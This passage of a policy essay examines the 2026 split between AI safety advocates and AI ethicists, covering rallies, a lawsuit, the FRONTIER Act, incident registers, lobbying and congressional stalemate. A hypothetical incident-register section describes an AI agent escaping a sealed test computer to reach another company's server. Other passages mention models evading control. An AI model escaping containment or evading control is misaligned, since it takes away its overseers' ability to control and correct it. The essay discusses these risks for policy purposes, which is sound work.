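The Future of Life Institute held its Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September, between the two letters, and several hundred people came. Sanders and Bannon got most of the attention. Curi's article listed Coxon among the scheduled speakers, along with Blackburn; Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus; and Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had just lost a congressional primary in which AI safety was a central issue. The article's guest list also included Garcia; Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers; the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt; the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco; and Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals.

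Although one of the leading doomer organisations ran the event, much of the talk was about other dangers. Sanders compared AI development to "racing towards a cliff" and asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with China to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. But he also warned that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs, Stan reports. Casar called for an end to the AI arms race, according to Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026). Weingarten, in her interview before the event, wanted politicians to treat safety as at least as important as innovation. As an example of what unions could do without Congress, she pointed to an agreement with Microsoft that keeps students' data out of AI training.

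Bannon blamed "the Oligarchs", who he said had lied about the dangers from the beginning. He also wanted to cut China off from American chips, which is hard to reconcile with Sanders's treaty. The two men agreed on who was to blame and the need to slow down, but not on what the United States should do next.

A month later, on 19 October, the ethicists held their own event, the People's AI Assembly, at Webster Hall in New York. It was organised by the AI Now Institute and More Perfect Union, a media organisation that covers workers and corporate power. *Zohran Mamdani Backs Major Expansion of New York’s Data Center Moratorium* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a queue around the block that included students with "no data center" signs, worried parents, and some employees of the companies being criticised. The crowd booed every technology executive shown in the opening video, Elon Musk most of all.

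The speakers included Zohran Mamdani, the city's mayor; Lina Khan, who ran the Federal Trade Commission under Biden; and the writers Naomi Klein, Arundhati Roy and Karen Hao. Coda Story titled its article about the night "Who will get to define the danger?", and most of the speakers defined the danger as the power of the companies. In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *When the Bubble Bursts* (2026), Klein called the opposition to AI "a resistance to oligarch power" and described AI as the last stage of fifty years of outsourcing by the state, in which the state outsources thinking itself. According to the AI Now Institute, Roy called AI "capitalism's final destination" on the same programme the next day.

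Klein and Bannon had blamed the same people, using nearly the same word. They seem unlikely to appear together, since Klein's new book with Astra Taylor is called *End Times Fascism*. Klein's and Bannon's remedies also have little in common. Taylor and Klein want to use the crash they expect in the AI business to rebuild public services, as Americans did in the New Deal.

Mamdani talked about what a city or state can do. He promised to press the governor to sign a bill that would pause new data centres using more than 20 megawatts. Her own executive order, which a later governor could cancel, pauses only those above 50. He defended his one-year ban on AI chatbots in schools up to eighth grade, and said children need to understand AI so they don't treat it as "almost divine". He also complained that national politicians describe AI as an arms race with China and push humane concerns aside.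 Casar had said much the same to the doomers' assembly.

Mamdani had also called the extinction warnings "incredibly alarming" on the day of the Washington assembly. The New York news site Hell Gate placed him in the "AI Doom Squad" for this, though Edwards (2026), in *Mayor Mamdani Joins AI Doom Squad*, noted that he wasn't very specific about what the city could do.

Khan raised a conflict between the two approaches. Some AI companies want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can agree to slow down and make their models safer. Khan told the crowd that nobody needs an exemption "to make sure your products are not hacking other governments." She is right that a company can secure its own systems without consulting its rivals. But acting alone doesn't solve the problem for a company that thinks its next model is too dangerous to build and expects a rival to build it anyway. Doomers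 have worried about that race for years. To Khan, a promise by the largest companies to slow down must look a lot like a cartel, and doomers would need to explain why the public could trust it.

### The lawsuit and the demands on candidates

Public Citizen, the consumer group Ralph Nader founded in 1971, signed the letter of 16 September and then went further than any of the doomer groups that signed it. On 12 November, it and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

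The case will be hard to win. California lets private plaintiffs bring this sort of claim only if they have lost money or property, and a judge would have to find it unfair to build a model that hasn't yet hurt them. But Public Citizen makes clever use of the company leaders' warnings about extinction by treating them as admissions, while many ethicists call such statements advertising. To defend themselves, the companies may have to argue that the warnings describe no danger that a court should act on, and that argument would be awkward to repeat at the next Senate hearing.

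Other groups took the same demands to the election. On 7 October Guardrails Action wrote to candidates, warning that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). That morning Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, reported that the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections), was targeting Democrats and Republicans backed by the AI industry in competitive districts.

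A campaign called Humans First asked politicians to pledge to refuse money from "Big AI", which it defined as eleven companies and anyone who had invested more than $150 million in them. Organisers presented the pledge at a meeting in a Manhattan church, which Spitfire News attended. The companies include Anthropic, OpenAI and the surveillance contractor Palantir. Many doomers would agree with grouping Anthropic with the others, but those who regard it as the careful laboratory would not, and some of their organisations may soon depend on donations from its employees.

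In November an adviser to the Guardrails Alliance tried to persuade doomers to see all the laboratories this way, in a post on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky started. The adviser managed Mamdani's general election campaign and before that worked for GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people and has long been popular with effective altruists. *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026) presents AI safety as the latest of the fights against corporate power that labour and the populist left have always led. The adviser argues that any rule that meaningfully reduces the risk of extinction will also reduce the companies' profits, so doomers should not expect help from Anthropic or OpenAI when it counts.

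That argument is mostly persuasive about a pause, which would stop the companies from selling better models, but less persuasive about licensing, which Deborah Raji expected to help the biggest companies.

The post also includes the ethicists' concerns, arguing that denying people health benefits, replacing their jobs without compensation and putting chatbots in schools all weaken society's ability to withstand a catastrophe. Doomers can easily accept this argument. Some ethicists will recognize an attitude they already dislike, because it justifies a sick person's benefits by what they add to everyone else's survival. Meredith Whittaker had earlier objected that doomers notice other people's suffering only when it threatens them too.

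### Who joined, and who stayed away?

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute launched in March, shows most clearly who belongs to the new coalition. Curi summarises it as a call to protect human agency, avoid concentrations of power and hold companies accountable. Its website displays the logos of 42 organisations. Only a few of them, such as PauseAI and ControlAI, work mainly on the doomers' central fear. The others include Christian organisations, children's safety campaigns, Public Citizen, Common Cause, and unions such as the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Eight of the 42 were also involved in the letter of 16 September.

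The declaration lists both progressives and doomers, but it doesn't show that the feud is over, because the progressives are mostly different people from the ones who had been arguing with the doomers since 2021. The logos of AI Now, DAIR and the Leadership Conference do not appear on it.

These newcomers have taken up the doomers' demands in some detail. For example, Design It For Us, a youth coalition that began by campaigning over social media, has made proposals that could have come from the Center for AI Safety. Its *Tell Congress* calls for safety standards for frontier companies, auditors stationed inside them and regulators with the power to block dangerous models. It also calls on Congress to let states go further.

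The AI Now Institute keeps its distance from all this partly because it dislikes talk of extinction, but it has also moved away from the bias measurements that made the ethicists well known. Its *A Roadmap for Action* says that the best-known accounts of AI risk concern either existential risk or "technically framed bias", and that both are "often disconnected from people’s material realities". The institute would rather talk about power, wages and who controls the infrastructure.

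The AI Now Institute's language has changed somewhat. When its senior director, Kate Brennan, joined a *New York Times* discussion of AI rules in October, the institute said she steered it away from "abstract risk" and toward harms caused by companies "willing to gamble with our lives and our economy". The first part repeats the claim that such risk is a distraction, but the second is almost word for word what Coxon said when he resigned. Even people who agree that companies are reckless can disagree about what to do about them, as the left does. Two days after the People's AI Assembly, Capelouto (2026), in *How AI divided New York’s democratic socialists*, found that the city's socialists were sure the AI industry was bad but disagreed about why.

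The two camps both fought preemption, each to protect the state laws it supported, and they will probably do so again whenever Congress tries to override the states. But they have not merged. On rules for frontier AI, the doomers found new partners among consumer groups, unions, churches and parents, without reconciling with Gebru or AI Now.

Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* describes a protest in London early in 2026, where Maxime Fournes of PauseAI told people marching for safety, labour, art and democracy that they did not agree on everything but had all concluded that AI companies should slow down. That shared demand was enough for a protest, but a Senate bill has to specify which systems it covers and who can sue, and the doomers' new partners can't speak for the Leadership Conference on either question. A senator who wants civil-rights groups to support a frontier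 safety bill will have to ask them separately, and will probably have to offer them something on discrimination.

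## Which rules could both camps support, and which divide them?

In 2024 Arnold and Toner listed six kinds of policy that they thought each camp could support for its own reasons. They didn't expect any of the six to be easy, and they didn't present the list as a complete programme.

Two House bills from 2026 contain versions of most of the six rules. In June the Republican Jay Obernolte of California and the Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On 23 July they introduced a revised version of its rules for frontier models as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The sponsors wrote most of these rules with catastrophes in mind, so the doomers would get more out of them than the ethicists would.

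### The six shared policies

| Policy | Why a doomer would want it | Why an ethicist would want it | Federal law in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise in government | Someone outside the laboratories has to judge whether a model is safe | Housing and benefits offices need staff who can question a vendor's software | A testing centre in the Commerce Department, with no statute behind it |
| Measurement | Tests could find a dangerous ability before release | Companies could no longer pick flattering figures and hide errors that hurt one group | Voluntary guidance |
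| Independent audits | Laboratories grade their own safety | Employers and vendors grade their own fairness | No general requirement |
| Incident reporting | Small escapes give warning of larger ones | One person's bad decision may be part of a pattern | No general requirement |
| Disclosure | Test results show what a model can do | Training data can show where bias comes from | Voluntary for frontier models |
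| Liability | Recklessness becomes expensive | Injured people get compensation | Ordinary injury and discrimination law |

The other items depend on government expertise. Arnold and Toner wanted higher government salaries, faster hiring and proper budgets. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that would require the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test each frontier model before release. If the centre missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway, so an understaffed centre would stop few releases.

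The June draft would write CAISI into law, give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay experts above the normal government scale, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. Coefficient Giving committed about three and a half times that annual amount to AI safety in 2025. The draft would also let the Labor Department hire up to 20 AI experts to research the labour market. The summary lists no money for investigating biased hiring software.

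The draft would also require any outside fellow doing AI work for a federal agency, and the head of that agency, to certify that the fellow will not perform "inherently governmental functions". This would partly answer the complaints about the Horizon fellowship, but it wouldn't cover fellows in Congress.

A science of measurement would replace much of today's "red teaming", in which testers try to provoke a model into misbehaving and report whatever they find. Two laboratories running the same test on the same model should get the same answer. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that reproducibility and transparency are core concerns in both fields' papers, so the camps already have common ground here. But ethicists already have usable measures, such as New York's ratio for hiring software, and mostly need the government to require them, while doomers still need research to produce a test for loss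 of control. The June draft offers research and voluntary standards, mainly on security.

Arnold and Toner suggested that agencies could buy only AI certified by an outside auditor, at least for some uses. They also suggested copying the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies' accounts. The FRONTIER Act resembles the second idea. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an outsider each year to check whether it had followed its own safety plan. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need a government-licensed auditor to judge, at least every six months, whether the plan was adequate. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on LessWrong, puts roughly five companies in this top tier.

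The bill's definition of "adequate" should worry both camps because it requires only that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor who believed a model would help cure cancer could therefore approve it despite a considerable chance of disaster. Doomers know how easily companies can promise such benefits, and ethicists will ask whether the people who benefit are the ones who bear the risk. A fixed limit on risk, like the one Heidy Khlaaf's reactor engineers use, would serve both camps better.

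The two camps might also agree on who should do the auditing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* recommends that the government do it at first, because there is no established private market for it. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government auditors could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier laboratories. Ethicists who feared in 2023 that underfunded outsiders would end up policing rich companies should find government auditing easier to accept.

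The two camps only partly agree on disclosure. Arnold and Toner wanted companies to reveal their training data, internal test results and risk management. The FRONTIER Act covers the last two, but only for catastrophic risk, and omits training data. Trahan's office told the Washington Examiner that the June draft would have overridden a California law that makes companies publish summaries of their training data (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026). The draft would also have given double back pay to whistleblowers who suffered retaliation for reporting a breach of federal AI law, though this probably would not have covered Timnit Gebru's research paper.

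Liability requires no new inspectors, because courts decide after the harm is done. Doomers see that delay as a weakness, since nobody could sue after human extinction. For ethicists the problem is proof, because people often don't know that an algorithm made the decision that hurt them. In October 2026 a House Democrat published a draft bill to make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) shows that a narrower bill, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, passed the Senate in January but had got no further by June. The Great American AI Act would have left ordinary injury claims alone but protected licensed auditors from claims over models they had audited, giving them less reason to be careful.

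### One register, two incidents

Suppose Congress created a single federal register of AI incidents, with its own investigators, and two reports arrived in the same week. In the first, a state's software misread a disabled man's medical records and cut off his home care. In the second, an AI agent escaped the sealed computer where a laboratory was testing it and reached another company's server. The laboratory shut the agent down six hours later, and nobody was hurt.

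Ethicists could learn from the man's case whether the same vendor's program had made the same mistake in other states, which his own appeal would never reveal. Doomers could learn how caseworkers behave when a program presents a wrong answer as certain. Many plans for controlling advanced AI assume that a person will catch its mistakes, but a caseworker approved this one, which is evidence against that assumption.

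Doomers would learn from the escape how the agent got out and whether it tried to hide. Ethicists would want to know whether the laboratory had followed ordinary security practice, and whether it sells the same model to hospitals or benefits offices. Both camps could use each report's figure for how long the failure lasted before anyone noticed. It was under six hours for the agent and could be months for the man.

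Under the FRONTIER Act, only the escape would count as a "critical safety incident." The bill's list of such incidents includes loss of control of a frontier model, even if it does no damage. The developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. The June draft allowed 15 days.

The man's case would fail for several reasons. The bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and a program that scores care needs is probably far smaller. The bill also limits "catastrophic risk" to a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. California's law uses similar figures, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. The harm must also come from a model helping with a weapon, committing a crime or cyberattack without meaningful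 human supervision, or evading control. Even if the program wrongly denied $10,000 each to 120,000 people, a total of $1.2 billion, the harm wouldn't qualify.

The camps would disagree first about what counts as an incident. Doomers want the register to include near misses, because the first real loss of control may leave no chance to learn from it. Ethicists would start with harm to a person, whatever software caused it, and might resent a register that included a test that harmed no one but left out a man who lost his care. The wording is also a problem for doomers, because the bill doesn't define "loss of control". A laboratory could argue that it never lost control of an agent that it stopped within six hours. OpenAI has already called its agents' activity in RubyGems "benign".

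The next dispute would be over reporting thresholds. Escapes are rare enough for the register to take every one, but a benefits agency that filed a report for each of its thousands of mistakes would make the escapes hard to find. It could instead send quarterly totals of the decisions it had reversed, broken down by program and by group, and file separate reports only when someone died or lost a home. Ethicists might accept totals, but only if people could still report their own cases, since agencies don't reverse every wrong decision.

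They would also need to settle who must report. The laboratory will usually know about an escape first. In the benefits case, the vendor may never hear of the mistake and the agency may think its decision was correct, so the man has to be able to file a report. The FRONTIER Act provides a confidential channel for the public, but only for critical safety incidents. It would require officials to review every report from a developer but allow them to ignore reports from the public.

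The two camps would also disagree about secrecy. The bill keeps reports confidential and gives Congress only anonymous totals, starting in 2028. Many doomers could accept some of this secrecy, since a detailed account of an escape might help someone repeat it, and companies may report more freely if they don't fear publicity. But the man's lawyer needs the vendor's name to find the other people it has harmed. The register could publish the names of benefits vendors and withhold the technical details of escapes.

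A shared register would work best with two forms and two groups of investigators. If one small staff ranked all the reports by how many people might die, it would never get to the home-care case.

### Which rules divide them?

Doomers want licensing because a check after release comes too late if the model has already escaped or strangers have copied it. Ethicists are divided on licensing. AI Now wants something similar, but Deborah Raji fears licensing would protect the largest companies.

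The FRONTIER Act would not require licensing. A large developer would have to file a statement of its owners and contacts and pay a fee before building or running a frontier model, but it would not need the government to approve the model. The commerce secretary could restrict a model in an emergency. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026), the developer could then demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Under licensing, the developer would have to justify the model instead. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state proposals have failed, while modest ones that resemble what companies already do have become law.

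Rules that apply only above a certain amount of computing power suit doomers much better than ethicists. Officials can estimate how much computing a model will use before its training ends, and small firms avoid the paperwork. But computing power is a poor guide to whether a system discriminates. The facial recognition program that led to Porcha Woodruff's arrest didn't need to be a frontier model. The threshold may fail doomers too, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computing. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the threshold but not lower it.

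Rules for freely downloadable models are even harder to agree on. Many doomers want limits because once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can copy them and train away the safeguards, and no emergency order can recall the copies. Some ethicists value these models because outsiders can examine them without a company's permission and small organisations can avoid depending on Google or OpenAI. Others point out that people use them to make sexual deepfakes. As a compromise, the FRONTIER Act allows companies to release weights but treats the release as a change that can require a new risk assessment.

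Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have made the clearest proposal for a pause. They want to ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison, according to *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026). Ethicists have little reason to fight for the ban because it would not stop any system that is harming someone now, and many think it lends credibility to a fantasy. But some of AI Now's allies would welcome the pause, since it would stop the leading companies from building stronger products. Nobody has defined superintelligence precisely enough for prosecutors to send someone to prison for violating the ban.

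The doomers go this far because they don't trust the milder rules to work. Some of the people who wrote those rules agree. In a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI wrote that coordinated efforts to slow development were "likely the only mechanisms" that could prevent a catastrophe. When the companies made similar calls, David Sacks and House Speaker Mike Johnson replied that the companies could slow down by themselves. Their answer, like Lina Khan's similar one, ignores the problem of a less careful rival.

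Pausing data centre construction has the broadest appeal, but people want it for different reasons. Neighbours and environmental groups object to the electricity and water that data centres use, and neighbours also object to the effect on their bills. Some doomers support a pause because frontier training needs enormous computing power. Neighbours might accept a data centre that paid for its own clean power, and doomers might accept one that ran only government-approved models, but neither condition would satisfy the other group. Doomers who worry about China also have a reason to hesitate, because a halt in the United States could move construction to countries where American officials can't inspect it.

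### What would the 2026 proposals trade away?

Ethicists have spent years winning state laws on discrimination, privacy and consumer protection, so they will look first at how a federal bill would affect those laws.

| Proposal | Main contents | Backers | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar ban | Ban on superintelligence, pause on advanced AI, prison terms | Sanders and Casar | No override reported |
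| Thune–Klobuchar plan | Testing and reporting of catastrophic risks, duty of care, government auditors | Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz in negotiations | Would block some laws on the risks of AI models |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Safety plans, incident reports, licensed audits, whistleblower protection, notice of AI layoffs | Obernolte, Trahan and four other House members | Would override laws on AI development for three years |
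| FRONTIER Act | Tiered audits, 72-hour reports, emergency orders | Obernolte, Trahan and at least four cosponsors | Would bar new state duties on catastrophic risk, with no end date |

The Thune–Klobuchar plan has the most powerful backers, since Thune leads the Senate and Cruz's committee oversees the Commerce Department. Rozen reports in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer is taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. The negotiators were also discussing a power to block unsafe models, though companies could challenge a block in federal court. An ethicist would recognise the "duty of care" from ordinary product law, but a Senate aide said in Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major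 risks* (2026) that the duty would be to prevent "catastrophic risks". It would therefore not protect someone whom a lending program wrongly refused a loan.

The negotiators had not published the exact scope of the override, so nobody could say which state laws it would block. By the end of September the talks had stalled. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement and that a committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Trump had already suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules.

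The most direct accusation of a bad trade came from Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, who told the Washington Examiner that the Great American AI Act would give up existing and future child-safety, civil-rights and consumer laws "for nothing in return". That overstates what the bill would give up, because the draft would have overridden only state laws aimed specifically at developing AI models and expressly spared laws on using them. New York City, for example, could still have made employers audit their hiring software. But the draft might well have overridden a state law requiring developers to test models for bias before selling them, which would have been a real loss for ethicists who want to hold the developer responsible as well as the employer.

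To help workers, the draft would have required employers to say when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff and to estimate its share of the job losses. Randi Weingarten of the teachers' union and Sara Nelson of the flight attendants' union still gave the draft a "hard no". On the doomers' side, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the audits but wanted states to keep leading. The Institute for Law and AI called the draft the best federal attempt so far to govern frontier AI, but thought Congress should not pass it without narrowing the override.

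Obernolte and Trahan did narrow the override of state laws. According to a bill summary by PRIA, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from creating new duties for developers only on transparency, audits and incident reports concerning catastrophic risk. States could still enforce general laws. Nathan Calvin of Encode called the bill "meaningfully better" than the draft in a statement published by Capitol Releases. But Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that loose drafting might let the bill override laws that protect patients and consumers. The group also objected that the override would start immediately and never expire, while the private auditing market would take years to develop.

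The bill's timetable supports that last objection. Officials would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing auditors, and the largest developers would have to hire an auditor within a year of the first suitable one getting its licence. Even if officials issued the first licence on day 180, these companies could go about eighteen months without the new assessments, and states could not impose similar rules in the meantime.

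To win over civil-rights groups, the sponsors could add the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, a separate bill against algorithmic discrimination that Steptoe's tracker listed in June. They would probably lose Republicans, since Trump has told agencies to stop giving priority to the kind of discrimination case the bill would encourage. An easier offer would be a sentence stating that the override affects no state law on discrimination, privacy or consumer protection, even a law that applies to developers. If the sponsors want to override only rules on catastrophic risk, they would give up nothing by adding that sentence.

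## How much of Washington's inaction does the feud explain?

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no broad law on AI, although pending bills contained much of what both camps want. In 2024 Arnold and Toner partly blamed the feud for this kind of failure, but said little about how a quarrel between advocates would stop a bill.

The feud could cause inaction in several ways. A Senate aide who hears one expert warn of extinction and another call it a fantasy may decide to wait until the experts agree. The camps may compete for the same few hearings, or damage each other's reputations until senators trust neither. Companies can use one camp's arguments against the other's bills. The camps may also have less influence than they would as a coalition, even if nobody in Congress has heard of the feud.

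### Do people in Congress blame the feud?

Aides rarely explain on the record why a bill stalled, so there is little testimony. Some of the best comes from the two congressmen who led the House task force on AI in 2024. In 2023 Ted Lieu, the Democrat, said he was "freaked out" by frontier models and called for regulation. A year later he said in Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* (2024) that being scared was not enough to write a law, because he "would need to know what is the threat or the harm". Jay Obernolte, the Republican, called licences for frontier models "the wrong path" and said his colleagues no longer expected "an army of evil robots".

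Lieu complained that the doomers were vague, not that the ethicists contradicted them, and a truce would not have made the doomers clearer. Politico attributed the change of mood to a campaign led by IBM and Meta, and Obernolte made his comments after months of conversations with IBM and its allies. Both men have since moved towards regulation, although the camps have not reconciled. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and Lieu was calling for a kill switch in September, after the attack on Hugging Face had given him a specific harm to cite.

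House Speaker Mike Johnson came closer to describing confusion. Basu reports that he said in September he would call the House back to vote on AI rules "if we had the solution". But he wanted to consult Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the big AI laboratories, so an agreement between MIRI and the AI Now Institute would not obviously have given him that solution.

If the camps were mainly competing for Congress's time, one should have gained what the other lost, but neither has gotten a law passed. In mid-September, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that three AI bills in the Senate had no timetable for a vote. They were Kennedy's kill switch bill, Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley's safety bill. Ethicists could fairly complain that all three were closer to the doomers' concerns, but stalled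 bills take up little of a committee's time.

The damage to experts' reputations is easier to document. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a biosecurity researcher in Washington described the arrival of effective altruists as "an epic infiltration", and asked for anonymity to avoid trouble with funders linked to the movement. Other researchers accused the movement's billionaire backers of creating a distraction. *Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress* (2013) offers a theory of why such remarks could matter, which is that busy staff save effort by judging a group's credibility more than its claims. An aide who has heard that the doomers are a billionaires' front, or that the ethicists are "denialists", might stop reading that group's memos. This is plausible, but nobody has named an office where it happened.

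Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, gave the best-known example of a company using one camp's argument against the other. He said people should focus on "current problems", such as whether they can detect AI-generated content, rather than "speculative future risks". Shakeel Hashim, who quotes the remark in Transformer, suspected that Meta was encouraging the infighting so that no regulation would pass.

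Clegg's choice of a current problem partly supports this suspicion, since labelling AI-generated pictures would cost Meta little, whereas a law on discrimination or surveillance might cost it a lot. But Meta was giving its models away for anyone to download, so it had its own reasons to oppose rules for frontier models. Clegg could have called the risks speculative even if no ethicist had. Marc Andreessen listed both camps among his enemies and didn't try to play them off against each other. At most, the ethicists made Clegg's argument sound more respectable, particularly to Democrats.

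### How much did the industry's money matter?

*Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, found that 3,570 people reported lobbying on AI at least once in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 1,332, or 11%, in 2022. The report also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Companies and trade groups accounted for 82% of these pairings, and unions, universities and advocacy groups of every kind made up the other 18%. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce alone had 91 lobbyists working on AI.

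These figures overstate the opposition to regulation. A lobbyist for a hospital association who mentioned AI once in a year of work on Medicare counts the same as one Meta employs to kill a bill. In Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026), a public affairs executive explained the growth by saying that "everyone suddenly has to take a position on AI". Public Citizen, which wants strong rules, concluded that the lobbyists had "effectively throttled" federal regulation, but its count doesn't measure what they achieved. Companies also hire more lobbyists when they think Congress may act.

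Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying*, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying, 61% more than a year earlier (POGO, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 2026). Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any big technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

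The doomers have plenty of money. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to AI safety in 2025, nearly three times what lobbyists earned from AI that year, so Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI can't be quite right that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", as he told POGO. But the companies have far more lobbyists, while most of Coefficient's largest grants pay for research and American tax law limits how much a charity can spend on lobbying.

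Political scientists are less sure than campaigners that money decides such contests. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues asked lobbyists what they were working on and followed 98 of those issues for about four years. Nothing changed on roughly 60% of them, and the side with more resources did not reliably win. Defenders of the status quo had the advantage because they could stop a proposal at any stage, while its supporters had to succeed at every one. Hojnacki, Leech and colleagues (2011) add that inequality may enter earlier, in the choice of issues, because lobbyists work on different subjects from those the public cares about. Companies may therefore have succeeded on AI partly because they wanted Congress to leave policy unchanged, which is what it does most often.

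Election spending is a separate kind of pressure. The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million to promote light regulation and a national rulebook that would override state laws. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another major donor. A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. Its organisers joked about calling it "z16a", Andreessen Horowitz's nickname spelled backwards, according to Gizmodo's *There’s an AI Industry Civil War Brewing in D.C.*

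Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the industry's political giving before the midterms at more than $180 million. That total includes Anthropic's money, so it doesn't measure spending against regulation. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress.

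The most expensive fight was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state law on AI safety, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of whether voters want regulation. Both networks grew cautious after the primaries. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

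Even a super PAC that loses races can influence legislators who are afraid of becoming its next target. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) argues that the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs, which the AI industry copied, owe much of their power in Congress to this fear. They maintain it partly by backing candidates who are certain to win and then advertising a high success rate. The fear should be weaker now, because the side that crypto and AI money supported lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a result (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). Leading the Future may have kept some members of Congress quiet for a year, but it did not exist in 2023 or 2024, when Congress also failed to act.

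### China, Congress and the veto

In September 2026 Trump dismissed the latest safety warnings, saying "Whoever wins AI wins", according to Basu. Industry lobbyists also cite the race with China to oppose safety rules. The race is a strong argument against a pause, and a fairly strong one against licensing if officials take months to decide. It hardly applies to audits of hiring software, which would not delay anyone's next model. Congress hasn't required those audits either, so fear of China can't explain all of Washington's inaction.

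Most bills fail, whatever their subject. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the Congress that began in January 2025. In recent Congresses, only one or two bills in a hundred have become law, and at that rate one or two of the 99 would pass. Congress did pass the Take It Down Act, on sexual deepfakes. The comparison is rough, because sponsors write some bills only for show and leaders fold others into larger laws, but it doesn't suggest that AI bills do much worse than the rest.

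The Kids Online Safety Act is a useful comparison because it stalled in Congress even though it had nothing to do with the risk of human extinction. Its supporters had a dispute of their own, with some civil-liberties groups that opposed the bill. But after years of campaigning by bereaved parents, the Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, and the House still never voted on it.

Neither party has a settled position on AI that advocates could adopt. Democrats generally want heavier regulation than Republicans, but in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, Touchberry (2026) found members "all over the map" even within their own parties. Basu adds that in September Democrats agreed the matter was urgent but had no common plan.

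The president's veto helps explain Washington's inaction only since January 2025. Biden would probably have signed an AI law in 2023 or 2024, but Republicans controlled the House. Under Trump, a law has needed either his signature or two-thirds of both chambers. With 53 Republicans in the Senate, a bill that every Democrat and independent supported would still have needed 20 Republicans to reach the 67 votes required to override a veto if all senators voted. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) gave Trump's opposition as the main reason consensus was hard to reach. A truce between doomers and ethicists would not have changed his mind, though it might have made a few Republicans more willing to defy him.

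### Why hasn't public support been enough?

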